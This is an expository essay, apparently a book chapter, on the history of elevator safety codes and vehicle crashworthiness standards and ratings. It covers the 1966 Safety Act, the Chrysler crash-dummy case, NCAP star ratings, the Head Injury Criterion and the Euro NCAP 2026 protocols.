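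At the Empire State Building, a local law kept elevators slower than experts thought necessary. The architects wanted elevators that ran at up to 1,200 feet per minute, but New York's 1911 code allowed only 700, a limit set with human operators in mind. Members of the national committee and city officials agreed that newer automatic controls made higher speeds safe, but the city couldn't revise its law before the building opened in May 1931. Otis installed fast elevators and ran them at the legal speed. According to ASME, after the law changed, Otis could readjust the controls on 54 of them and have the city reinspect them at the higher speeds.

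Adoption alone didn't guarantee compliance. In the interlock survey, all of Pennsylvania's landings outside the largest cities had the required interlocks. In New Jersey, 559 of 1,466 landings lacked them, though some of the older devices there predated the law. Oakes and Dickinson described an unnamed state where the interlock law seemed little known and officials in the larger cities had made no particular effort to enforce it. Many owners there had installed interlocks only after an insurance company's inspector notified them. Insurers paid for accidents, so they had a reason to check whatever the state's budget.

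### The inspectors' manual and inspection today

In 1937 the committee published a manual for inspectors alongside the fourth edition of the code. Gray, in *The First Elevator Inspectors' Manual*, lists nine members of the group that wrote the manual. An insurance company's engineering manager chaired the group, and the other members included a former chief elevator inspector for New York City, the president of Gurney Elevator, and Reppert of Otis. The group separated routine inspection of elevators in service from the initial inspection of new ones.

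For a routine inspection, one inspector carried a flashlight, a ruler, a thickness gauge, a small hammer, chalk and a metal mirror. The inspector tapped the overhead pulleys and listened, since cracked metal gives a dull sound. To find a hairline crack, the inspector spread oil on the metal, wiped it off and coated the surface with chalk, which showed where oil had seeped in. The manual also warned about what building staff did to keep elevators running, such as replacing fuses with nails or heavy wire, which tests of new elevators would not have found.

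The initial inspection took two people and measured performance. They loaded the car with its full contract load, using weights that the manual expected the manufacturer to supply, and timed it between two floors. The speed in feet per minute was

S = 60*h* ÷ *t*,

where *h* is the distance in feet and *t* the time in seconds. A car that covered 100 feet in 15 seconds was moving at 400 feet per minute. Gray points out that the manual gave no clear instruction on when to start and stop the watch, so two inspectors could get different speeds from the same elevator. A tachometer held against the moving rope gave a more precise reading, if the inspector could keep it steady.

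Modern practice keeps this division. An important part of an acceptance test is checking the car safety, the descendant of Otis's pawls, which a governor triggers when the car goes too fast. The mechanic typically puts test weights in the car, trips the governor and measures how far the car slides before it stops. For one type of safety, ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2023) sets both a minimum and a maximum stopping distance, because too sudden a stop can injure passengers.

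Inspectors then check periodically for wear, damage and tampering. The code recommends how many months to leave between different inspections and tests, but the local authority decides what the law requires. The section titled "Periodic Inspections and Tests" in the 2004 edition is now "Periodic Inspections and Witnessing of Tests", and the current edition puts testing under maintenance. So the elevator company's mechanic often runs the test while an inspector watches, much as Colorado's rules require for new elevators. This uses the mechanic's skill well, but it works only if the inspector knows enough to notice a test done badly.

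### Elevators without operators

The 1921 code already had a provision for push-button elevators, and the 1937 inspectors' manual included a check for floor buttons that stuck. After the Second World War, the modern elevator without an operator was one of the changes that persuaded the committee to rewrite the whole code. Fifteen or more subcommittees, with over 150 members, drafted the 1955 edition and circulated it widely for comment.

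An operator judged when the car was full, started and stopped it, and could go for help. Some cities made operators pass an examination. Training was often poor, though. Oakes and Dickinson found that operators in ordinary busy buildings hardly ever received definite instructions. Still, an owner could train an operator or replace a careless one, but could not train or replace the passengers.

In an elevator without an operator, nobody could turn away people squeezing into a full car. The 1955 code therefore required passenger elevators to handle a 25% overload, ASME reports. A car rated for 2,000 pounds had to handle 2,500, or about three extra adults. The designers now planned for passengers who ignored the load limit instead of relying on somebody to enforce it. By the first section's definitions, this was a move toward a user-centered standard, although the code still considered only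 users' weight.

Later rules covered how passengers could call for help. In 1972 the committee explained that an elevator without a designated operator needed an electric bell that a passenger could ring from the car. It also needed a means of two-way conversation, unless its landings spanned no more than 65 feet and neighboring landings were no more than 15 feet apart. Both devices relied on sound, which later became a problem for deaf passengers.

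### How much to rely on the industry

A committee without makers would probably have written worse rules and had more trouble persuading cities to adopt them. Makers and mechanics knew how equipment failed, which rules a builder could follow, and which would have locked in a bad design. Outsiders could use this knowledge without taking the makers' word for it. From 1926, a subcommittee tested car safeties and oil buffers, which cushion a car at the bottom of the shaft, at the Bureau of Standards, and the results went into the 1931 code.

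The dependence is most worrying with new technology, when the maker may be the only party with much evidence. ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (1981), a handbook to the code, concedes that the code can't cover a new technology before anyone has field experience with it. An industry may also prefer a standard it helps write over one that a government writes alone. The stated aim of the British code of 1935, which drew on the American one, was to avoid "the difficulties inherent in official or departmental control" (quoted in Gray, *The 1935 Code of Practice for the Installation of Lifts and Escalators*). Those difficulties could mean clumsy rules or strict ones.

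ASME's procedures now require a balanced committee and a period of public comment. These are real safeguards, but commenting on a technical code takes time and knowledge that few passengers have. The 2003 roster included officials, consultants and a union member, but listed nobody as representing passengers.

People outside the industry who had their own evidence probably protected passengers in the early decades more than the exact number of industry seats did. Coroners counted deaths, insurers sent inspectors, and the Bureau of Standards went to look at the locks. In 2007, ASME tried to build a similar outside check into a performance-based code, after companies had developed coated steel belts and synthetic ropes that the existing code didn't allow for. A maker can use a new design under the performance-based code by showing that it is as safe as the ordinary rules require, but an accredited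 outside organization has to validate the analysis.

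## From blaming the driver to testing the car

Elevator inventors assumed that a passenger should survive a broken rope, but for decades few people assumed the same about car crashes. Carmakers tested for many things, but no public test measured crashworthiness, which is how well a car protects the people inside it in a crash. Crashworthiness had to become a recognized goal before anyone could write a standard for it. Weidinger and colleagues describe this as a change in the measurement target, the concept a test is meant to measure.

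### What early car tests measured

Early buyers wanted to know whether a car would get them home. Motor clubs held reliability trials, long road runs in which officials penalized cars for breakdowns and late arrivals. Makers later built private test tracks, such as the proving ground that General Motors (GM) opened at Milford, Michigan, in 1924. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) wrote standards for parts and materials, which let car makers buy the same part from several suppliers.

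A car could do well on all of these tests and still have a rigid steering column pointed at the driver's chest. GM was running cars into a barrier at Milford by the 1930s, so the industry knew how to stage a crash. But nobody outside the companies required cars to provide a minimum level of protection.

Public efforts went into drivers instead, through driver education, licensing and laws against drunk driving. This was reasonable, since drunk drivers do cause crashes, but what causes a crash is a separate question from what causes the injuries. In 1966 a Senate committee complained that concern about "the 'nut behind the wheel'" had overshadowed the role of the car. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes the committee's report in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), discussed below.

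Some judges also treated crashes as outside a car maker's responsibility. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), another appeals court ruled that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even if the maker could foresee them. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit quoted that passage and rejected it.

### The second collision

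In a crash, the car hits something, and a moment later the people inside hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windshield. This later impact is called the *second collision*. A driver may be entirely to blame for the first collision but does not control how hard the dashboard is.

Hugh De Haven came to this idea through a plane crash. In *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, Nader recounts how De Haven, then a trainee pilot, fell 500 feet in his plane after a mid-air collision in 1917. He survived with two broken legs and a ruptured pancreas. Other pilots credited luck, but De Haven thought the structure around him might explain his survival.

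In 1942 De Haven published a study of eight people who had survived falls, most of whom he found through newspaper clippings. He estimated the forces on each body and compared them with the injuries. In *Applied Minds*, Madhavan describes one of them, a 27-year-old woman who broke through a pine roof and landed on her head at 40 miles per hour. She survived with a cut scalp and a fractured neck vertebra. De Haven concluded that the body could briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity, and that better structures could "enhance survival" in plane and car crashes.

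De Haven's eight well-documented cases of people surviving falls were enough to show that the human body can survive a violent stop. If it never could, redesigning dashboards would be pointless. He didn't need to know how often people survive such falls, which he could not have estimated from these cases because he did not count the people who died.

The force depends heavily on the stopping distance. For a person who stops from a speed of *v* feet per second over *d* feet, the average deceleration in multiples of gravity, written g, is

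*v*² ÷ (64.4 × *d*).

At 30 miles per hour, *v* is 44 feet per second, so the average deceleration is about 30 ÷ *d* g, with *d* in feet. A person who stops against a hard surface that gives by one inch undergoes about 360 g, compared with about 12 g for a person slowed by an air bag over two and a half feet. Real stops are uneven, so the peaks are higher, but this difference is why padding and yielding metal can save a life.

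De Haven later directed crash-injury research at Cornell University, first on aircraft and then on cars. According to the Henry Ford museum's *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car*, Cornell and the insurer Liberty Mutual began working together in 1951. Police officers and emergency room doctors supplied the accident and medical records. The researchers found early on that car doors often burst open in crashes, throwing people out.

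Garrett, who headed the Cornell project's analysis branch, reported in 1961 that 12.1% of ejected occupants had died, compared with 2.5% of those who stayed inside. Some of this fivefold difference came from the severity of the crashes, because a crash violent enough to tear a door open is also more likely to kill someone who stays in the seat. But the difference persisted when Garrett's team looked at particular speeds and types of accident, and in some, such as rollovers, the ratio was as high as 20 to 1. Stronger door latches were therefore likely to save lives, though no one could yet say exactly how many.

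### How the 1966 Act passed

By the early 1960s, researchers had a good idea of what was injuring people in cars, but no federal agency could make carmakers act on it. In 1965 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on traffic safety, where GM's president agreed that carmakers must keep looking for ways to improve "the built-in protection for car occupants". That November, Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The book argued that the handling of GM's Chevrolet Corvair could cause crashes, and that badly designed car interiors injured people in the "second collision", when occupants hit the inside of the car.

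GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader's personal life. When this came out, the company's president apologized to him at a Senate hearing in March 1966. The affair brought a great deal of publicity to the bill that became the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which President Johnson signed that September. A later section considers how much such scandals matter.

Under the Act, a minimum standard for a car's "performance" must be practicable, meet "the need for motor vehicle safety" and provide "objective criteria".

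"Performance" means that officials set a result and carmakers choose how to reach it. For example, a standard can set a car's maximum stopping distance, but it should not prescribe the design of the brakes. "Practicable" covers both technology and cost. The carmakers' trade association wanted Congress to tie standards to the industry's "customary model changes", but Congress refused. The Sixth Circuit later held that the government could require technology that did not exist yet, though not the impossible. Under the second condition, standards must serve safety, and the Act told officials to consider the available crash data.

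Objectivity matters because each maker certifies its own cars, and the government can then test them itself. A company that has passed its own test needs to know that the government's test will give the same result. Under the original Act, the government could seek fines of up to $1,000 for each car that failed, to a maximum of $400,000.

In *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness*, Hollowell and Hackney describe the resulting standards. Most of the first ones took effect on January 1, 1968. Cornell's researchers had found that the leading sources of injury were ejection, the steering wheel, the instrument panel and the windshield, and early standards addressed all four.

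| Source of injury | Standard | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection | No. 206 | Door latches and hinges withstand set loads |
| Steering wheel | Nos. 203 and 204 | The steering system yields under the driver's chest, and the column moves back only a limited distance |
| Instrument panel | No. 201 | Padding on the panel and other interior surfaces |
| Windshield | No. 205 | Glass that reduces cuts and is hard to break through |

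### A dummy with an undefined neck

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts. But according to the record in the *Chrysler* case, only about 20–30% of people used lap belts, and 1–5% used a lap belt with a shoulder harness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency responsible for the standards, therefore revised the rule to require "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupant. In practice this meant air bags, and every new car would have to comply by August 1975.

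In the main test, a car carrying dummies would hit a fixed barrier head-on at 30 miles per hour. Apart from very short peaks, the deceleration of a dummy's chest could not exceed 60 g. By the formula above, even a perfectly smooth stop within that limit takes at least 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5 feet, or six inches. The load on each upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds, and a separate index for the head combined the size and duration of the deceleration.

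NHTSA took the dummy's specifications from an SAE document that left many details unspecified. The neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, and its stiffness affected the forces that instruments recorded in the head. The chest and the head covering could also vary. Two laboratories might each build a dummy that met the specifications, crash identical cars and record 55 g in one chest and 65 g in the other, so that only the first car passed. SAE's own dummy subcommittee had warned in 1971 that the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

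Chrysler and other makers challenged the rule, and the Sixth Circuit struck down the dummy requirement. The court held that an objective test must give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions. The procedure must be rational, and passing must depend on instrument readings, not anyone's opinion. The judges took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that sided with NHTSA in the case but had earlier criticized the dummy.

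NHTSA had promised not to penalize a carmaker whose cars passed a proper test but failed the government's because of differences between dummies. The court rejected this promise because officials would have to judge whether the dummies had caused the failure. It ordered NHTSA to write better specifications and to delay the air bag requirement until carmakers had had reasonable time to use them.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" should simply mean measurable, as a limit of 60 g is. He argued that engineers develop new tests when new technology requires them, so insisting on a finished dummy first put "the cart before the horse". He thought NHTSA could have required the manufacturers to help develop the dummy along with the air bag.

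The majority had the better argument about fairness, since a company can't reliably design for a limit that depends on whose dummy the government uses. Miller feared that the ruling would postpone air bags indefinitely, and NHTSA did not begin phasing in a general requirement for passive protection until the 1987 models. But the dummy probably caused little of that delay, because NHTSA issued detailed specifications for a new one in August 1973, less than a year after the ruling. Successive administrations then postponed, revived and withdrew the requirement for other reasons.

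The makers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what would happen to a human body. The court did not decide this, because it had already found the dummy unreliable. A precise blueprint gives every dummy the same neck, so laboratories get more similar results, but it doesn't make that neck behave more like a person's. Real necks vary in strength and stiffness, and real passengers lean forward, slouch and come in many sizes. A maker could tune an air bag to protect a standard body in a standard posture while protecting other people less well.

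As with the dresser test, making the test repeatable makes it somewhat less realistic, but NHTSA could recover some of that realism. It could add a small dummy, a large one and several seating positions, each specified as exactly as the first. Every addition would make the test more expensive, and each dummy would still represent only one kind of person.

### Liability beyond the standard

Crashworthiness also entered the law through private lawsuits. In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft into his head. The solid shaft began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tires, so it was one of the first parts hit. Larsen claimed that the design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash.

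GM replied that it had no duty to make a car safer to collide in, and the trial judge agreed. The Eighth Circuit reversed that decision, reasoning that cars are intended for travel on public roads and that some collisions are an inevitable part of such travel. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. They assumed for the appeal that the Corvair's steering was defective, without deciding whether it was, and sent the case back to the trial court.

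The ruling makes a manufacturer liable only for the harm its faulty design adds to a crash. If a crash would have broken a driver's leg in any car, and a badly designed steering shaft also fractured the driver's skull, the manufacturer owes damages only for the skull fracture. GM objected that separating the injuries would be difficult, but the judges answered that juries already made similar divisions in other cases. A later court, in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* (1976), called *Larsen* the "landmark decision" on injuries of this kind.

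Congress had also written into the 1966 Act that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability under common law, the law judges develop through their rulings. A carmaker could therefore pass every government test and still lose a lawsuit over a hazard the tests left out. This gave companies a reason to look beyond the tests, but lawsuits were much less predictable than standards, because a jury considers one crash after it has happened and two juries can disagree about the same steering column.

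### How many lives safer cars saved

In the NHTSA report *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimates that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Kahane calculated this figure from the deaths that did occur, using NHTSA's existing estimates of each device's effect. NHTSA had made those estimates by comparing crashes of vehicles built just before and just after makers introduced each device. Kahane's example starts with 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in head-on crashes with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 equipment.

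| Equipment added | Reduction in remaining deaths | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 |
| Lap and shoulder belt, fastened | 42% | 510 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 |

The model runs this calculation backward. If 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in cars with all three devices, the estimate is that 1,000 would have died without them, so the devices saved 619. Kahane applied this method to national records of fatal crashes, which begin in 1975, and extended it back to 1960. The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates for the individual devices. It also assumes that people would have driven the same way in less protective cars. The total is given to the last digit, which makes it look far more precise than it is.

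The method is still much better than crediting cars with the whole fall in deaths. From 1960 to 2012, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell 81%. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction to vehicle equipment and a 57% reduction to everything else, including better roads, better medicine and changes in who was driving. The two reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19, or 19% of the original rate.

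In 1966 the Senate committee warned that 100,000 Americans would die in car accidents in 1975 unless something changed. About 45,000 died, but Kahane's model credits vehicle equipment with saving only 3,058 lives that year. Many older cars were still in use, and the committee's forecast had probably been too high. Weidinger and colleagues quote a 1985 claim by Nader that safety programs had already saved more than 150,000 lives. Kahane's annual figures add up to about 61,000 by the end of that year, although Nader may have been counting more than vehicle equipment.

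The 613,501 lives can't all be credited to regulation either, because Kahane includes equipment that makers installed voluntarily or before a standard required it. GM, for example, put an energy-absorbing steering column in its 1967 cars. Marquis, in *The General Motors energy absorbing column*, says the company based the column on tests of many vehicles. Only about 1,800 lives were saved before 1968, so the early start makes little difference to the total. But the model doesn't estimate how much of the later equipment companies would have installed without a federal rule. Some may have installed it anyway because of lawsuits like Larsen's, or because buyers wanted safer cars.

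Much of the benefit also depended on whether people wore their seat belts. Belts account for more than 330,000 of the lives saved, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The annual number of lives saved by all equipment rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, mainly because states began requiring people to wear belts that had been in their cars for years, most of them because of federal standards.

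NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer, higher figure, crediting the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. It announces research that includes a cost-benefit report by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024). Most of the increase probably comes from the longer period, since seven more years at the 2012 rate would bring Kahane's earlier total to about 807,000. According to Collision Repair Mag, NHTSA estimates the benefits at $17.3 trillion in 2019 dollars, against costs of roughly $1 trillion. Even if regulation deserved credit for only a quarter of those benefits, that share would be more than four times the full cost.

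## Minimum standards and published crash ratings

If a minimum standard limits the acceleration of a crash dummy's chest to 60 g, a car that records 35 g and a car that records 59 g both pass, so the maker of the second car gains nothing under the standard by improving it. A published rating ranks the first car higher. The rating has no legal pass mark, so a company may sell a car with a very poor rating as long as the car meets every minimum standard.

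The table shows how the two systems differed in the United States in 2005. It draws on *Vehicle Safety* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

| | Minimum standard | Published rating |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the frontal test with belted dummies | 30 mph | 35 mph |
| Speed of the side test | 33.5 mph | 38.5 mph |
| Who vouches for the result? | The maker, with a limited number of checks by NHTSA | NHTSA, which buys cars from dealers and hires laboratories to crash them |
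| Which cars? | All new cars | Models that make up about 85% of sales |
| Result | Pass or fail | One to five stars |
| Cost of a bad result | Fines, recalls and lawsuits | Bad publicity |

The extra 5 mph, from 30 to 35, gives a car about 36% more kinetic energy, because energy rises with the square of speed ((35 ÷ 30)² ≈ 1.36). Two cars that both cope at 30 mph may perform quite differently at 35.

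### The 1972 Act and the first tests

The law behind the ratings, the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act of 1972, directed the government to tell buyers how crashworthy each model was, how easily it was damaged, how easy it was to repair and what it cost to insure. The National Academies' *Shopping for Safety* (1996) says the aims were to help people choose and to give makers a commercial reason to build better cars. NHTSA took six years to set up its main response on safety, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP).

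Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA at the time, gave this account in a 2019 speech on the website of NRSPP, an Australian road safety program. NHTSA had just issued its air bag rule, with a 30 mph test, after ten years of controversy, and raising the speed was politically impossible. Two of the agency's engineers suggested crashing cars at 35 mph anyway and publishing the results. In spring 1978, GM's president told Claybrook that the company tested its cars at only 31 mph to check that they met the 30 mph standard. She had assumed that carmakers left a margin of 4 or 5 mph so that small manufacturing variations would not push any car below the standard.

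The program had no budget, so Claybrook used enforcement money and ran the enforcement tests at 35 mph. A car that met the limits at that speed also counted as complying with the standard, so one crash served for both the rating and enforcement. If the car failed to meet the limits, NHTSA crashed a second one at 30 mph.

Accounts differ on whether the program started in 1978 or 1979. According to GAO, NHTSA ran the first tests in 1978 on 1979 model-year cars. Claybrook recalls releasing the first results at a press conference in early spring 1979, but remembers the cars as 1978 models. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) says that the agency established the program in 1978 and began frontal testing in 1979. That 1979 date may refer to the model year.

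### "Safety doesn't sell"

Carmakers doubted that any of this would interest buyers. In 1980 a Ford vice president told Jack Gillis, a young NHTSA employee, that safety doesn't sell. *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, a 2021 Motherboard article, explains that Ford had once tried to market its cars as the safest on the road and concluded that people say they care about safety but forget it in the showroom.

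That was weak evidence about what buyers wanted, because they had no good way to tell which car was safer. Gillis ran focus groups and found that people ignored safety because they believed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe. Buyers who thought all cars were equally safe had no reason to ask a dealer about crash protection.

NHTSA was also receiving about 200,000 letters a year from people asking for safety information. Gillis put the crash results into a booklet, *The Car Book*, which showed that most of the cars failed at 35 mph. When Claybrook offered it free on Phil Donahue's television show, 450,000 viewers asked for a copy. But sending a letter or requesting a free booklet costs almost nothing, so neither number shows that people would pay more for a safer car.

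The carmakers' behavior is better evidence that buyers care about crash ratings. Japanese small cars did badly in the first tests, and their makers redesigned them. American companies, whose cars had done better, spent millions attacking the program, Gillis writes in Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA’s New Car Assessment Program* (2019). Gillis supports the program, but nobody disputes that the same companies later used crash ratings heavily in their advertisements, which would have wasted money if buyers didn't care.

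Ford's executive had a point, though. The surveys the National Academies reviewed suggested that people first settled on a type of vehicle to suit their needs and budget, then used safety to choose among models. A rating could lead a buyer to choose a different small car, but was less likely to lead them to choose a different type of vehicle.

### A crash in Buffalo

On December 17, 2025, the contractor Calspan crashed a 2026 Hyundai Palisade, a large SUV, at its laboratory in Buffalo, New York. *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test* (Marshall and Hansen, 2026) describes the procedure. Technicians filled the fuel tank to about 93% with a solvent in place of gasoline. They removed the third-row seats and added ballast to bring the vehicle, with its dummies and a standard load of luggage, to 2,323 kilograms. A dummy the size of an average man sat in the driver's seat,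 which was set halfway along its track. A dummy the size of a small woman sat in the passenger seat, which was set as far forward as it would go. Both dummies wore seat belts.

The Palisade hit a rigid wall head-on at 56.31 km/h, or 35 mph. The wall held 128 force sensors, and the dummies had instruments in the head, neck, chest, pelvis and legs. In all, the equipment recorded 230 channels of data, and 16 cameras filmed at 1,000 frames per second. The front of the vehicle crumpled by 506 millimeters, about 20 inches. The stopping-distance formula in the previous section gives an average deceleration of about 25 g for the vehicle, or somewhat less, since bent metal springs back a little after the crash.

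| Measurement | Driver | Limit | Passenger | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head Injury Criterion | 193 | 700 | 338 | 700 |
| Chest compression (mm) | 22 | 63 | 18 | 52 |
| Neck injury index | 0.22 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Higher of the two thigh loads (newtons) | 1,620 | 10,008 | 2,161 | 6,805 |

Every reading was less than half its limit. The doors still opened, and no solvent leaked even when the technicians rolled the wrecked vehicle over to check.

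One crash can't show how much the readings would change with a second Palisade. The National Academies complained in 1996 that NHTSA crashed only one car of each model, because of the cost, and published the scores without any indication of their uncertainty.

### The Head Injury Criterion

A blow to the head is more dangerous if it is harder or lasts longer. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) combines the two into one number. If *a* is the acceleration of the dummy's head in multiples of gravity, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the start and end of an interval in seconds, then

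HIC = the maximum of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × [average of *a* from *t*₁ to *t*₂]²·⁵.

The average is the integral of *a* over the interval, divided by the interval's length. A computer does the calculation for every interval up to a set maximum length and keeps the highest result. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the HIC by about 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles it.

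For many years the maximum interval was 36 milliseconds, as NHTSA confirmed in reply to a 1987 query from Mercedes-Benz, and the limit was 1,000. Suppose a head undergoes a constant 60 g for 36 milliseconds. The result is

0.036 × 60²·⁵ = 0.036 × 27,885 ≈ 1,004,

which is just over the old limit.

The newer rule uses a maximum interval of 15 milliseconds and a limit of 700. According to the rating guidelines of IIHS, the insurers' crash-testing institute, a score of 700 corresponds to about a 5% risk of severe head injury. The change made the test harder for short, sharp impacts, such as a head hitting a pillar, and easier for long, smooth ones. The 60 g blow now scores 0.015 × 27,885 ≈ 418 and passes. A constant 80 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 859, which would have passed under the old rule but fails under the new one.

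### From injury scores to stars

At first, NHTSA published the injury scores themselves, which meant little to most shoppers. After Congress asked for something clearer in 1992, the agency tried several formats on focus groups, which preferred stars. The first star ratings came with the 1994 model year (Hackney and Kahane, 1995, *The New Car Assessment Program*).

GAO explains how the original frontal rating worked. Researchers had applied forces to biological specimens and studied real crashes to estimate how likely a given reading was to mean a severe injury. NHTSA used the resulting curves to turn the HIC into a probability of severe head injury, *H*, and the chest deceleration into a probability of severe chest injury, *C*. The chance of at least one of these injuries was

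*H* + *C* − (*H* × *C*).

With a 10% risk to the head and 15% to the chest, the combined risk is 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.015 = 0.235, or 23.5%. Subtracting 0.015 avoids counting people with both injuries twice. That figure is correct only if the two injuries are independent, which is doubtful, since whatever leaves a driver's chest badly protected may well do the same for the head. Cars with a lower combined risk earned more stars.

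Star ratings are easy to misread. Critics told GAO that most people would happily stay in a three-star hotel, so buyers may not see three stars as a warning. Frontal ratings also mean different things for small and large cars. The test drives each car into a solid wall, which is like hitting an identical car coming the other way at the same speed, so a small car's rating reflects a collision with another small car. NHTSA's frontal ratings are comparable only between vehicles of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other. If a five-star small car collided with a four-star Palisade, the small car's occupants could still fare much worse.

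### The insurers' offset test

In most frontal crashes, only part of the front end hits something. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, began publishing ratings from an *offset* test in the mid-1990s. The car travels at 40 mph and hits a barrier that crumples like another car, with about 40% of its width, on the driver's side, making contact. The full-width test stops the whole car abruptly, so it is demanding on belts and air bags. The offset test concentrates the force on one side and mainly shows whether the cabin keeps its shape. A car can do well on one and badly on the other, so a program that runs only one lets manufacturers design for that test and neglect the protection the other measures.

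The choice of barrier and measurements can greatly change a car's grade. In 2003 IIHS introduced a side test with a tall barrier shaped like the front of an SUV. It rated 27 vehicles "poor", mainly because they had no side air bags. GAO found that NHTSA had given 21 of those 27 four or five stars. NHTSA's barrier was lower, and its side rating left out head injuries. Both sets of results could be repeatable, but a buyer worried about being hit by an SUV would have learned much more from the IIHS test.

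### Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP, the European crash rating program, published its first results in February 1997. Carmakers complained that its criteria were so severe that no car could ever earn four stars for protecting its occupants. That July, Volvo's S40 earned four stars. Volvo had designed the S40 before Euro NCAP published anything, so the rating was already achievable when carmakers called it impossible. Their complaint was more reasonable if they meant that they couldn't quickly fix the cars already on sale.

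Several governments, motor clubs and consumer groups sponsor the program. Carmakers take part in its technical discussions, but the sponsors make the decisions. The program used the offset test and, unlike NHTSA at the time, rated protection for pedestrians. It also let inspectors lower a score after examining the wreck. For example, a car could lose points if the steering column had moved into the cabin, even if the dummy was unharmed, because a real driver might sit differently.

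NHTSA officials told GAO that such judgments are subjective and hard to repeat, and several makers agreed. The dispute over the dummy's neck in the *Chrysler* case was much the same. A maker loses some sales if inspectors misjudge its car in a rating, but it can be stopped from selling the car if they misjudge it under a standard, so it seems reasonable to allow inspectors more discretion in ratings.

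### Why ratings bunch at the top

In 2004, more than 95% of the vehicles in NHTSA's frontal and side crash tests earned four or five stars. By the 2020 model year, according to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, 73% of the 353 rated vehicles had five stars and all but one of the rest had four. Gillis calls this "starflation".

When a crash test and its grades stay fixed, ratings bunch at the top almost automatically. Each star rating stands for a set level of risk, so any number of cars can earn five stars. Manufacturers know the crash speed, barrier and dummy years ahead, and can redesign a car until it earns five stars. Some of this improvement is real, since a car that protects people better at 35 mph probably does so in many similar crashes. But once nearly every car has top marks, buyers can't use the ratings to choose between them, and manufacturers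 have little reason to make further improvements.

In the United States, NHTSA also raised the speed of the compulsory frontal test with belted dummies to 35 mph, matching the speed used for its frontal rating. It phased in the higher speed for vehicles built after September 1, 2007.

One remedy is to grade cars against each other. *The Car Book*, which Gillis began publishing privately when the Reagan administration stopped publishing it, uses NHTSA data to score cars from 1 to 10. This makes the differences between cars visible again, but some of them may be due to chance because the data come from one crash per model.

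Gillis also wants faster tests. Hackney and Kahane discuss an old worry about this approach, that a front end designed for one severe crash may be wrong for others. A stiffer structure might help at high speed but stop the occupants too abruptly in a milder crash. Some experts told GAO that carmakers had already stiffened large vehicles to improve their scores, which made them more dangerous to smaller cars.

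### Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols

Euro NCAP's remedy is to keep changing the test. Euro NCAP (2025) describes its 2026 protocols as the largest revision since it introduced an overall rating in 2009. A car now receives a score out of 100 in each of four areas:

- Safe driving, which includes monitoring the driver's attention and providing physical buttons for common controls
- Crash avoidance, which includes automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists
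- Crash protection, with occupants of more ages and sizes than before
- Post-crash safety, which includes electric door handles that still work after an impact

Minimum thresholds in each area determine the overall star rating, so a carmaker can't make up for a weak cabin with good lane-keeping software. Euro NCAP also now tests some driver aids on ordinary roads, after drivers complained about annoying warnings. Drivers get no benefit from a system they switch off, even if it works perfectly on a test track.

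Euro NCAP will revise the protocols every three years, and *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* says work on the 2029 round is already under way. Regular revision keeps scores from bunching for long, but it also means that a five-star rating from 2020 is not equivalent to one from 2026. The revisions cost carmakers money, and some told GAO they had received only six months' notice of earlier changes.

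### The delayed American revision

NHTSA has moved much more slowly. It asked for comments on an overhaul in 2013, announced one in 2015 and never adopted it. In late 2024 it decided to add a pedestrian protection test and four driver aids, starting with 2026 models: blind spot warning, blind spot intervention, lane keeping assistance and automatic braking for pedestrians. In April 2025 the carmakers' trade association asked for a delay, partly because NHTSA had not published the pedestrian test procedure. NHTSA postponed the changes by a year.

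The new items in NHTSA's ratings now apply to 2027 models. In September 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced that 102 models from ten makers had met the pedestrian criteria. Instead of stars, the new items carry a pass or fail result, and makers can earn a pass by declaring that their vehicles meet the criteria. In both respects they look more like a minimum standard than the original crash ratings do, although a car that fails can still go on sale.

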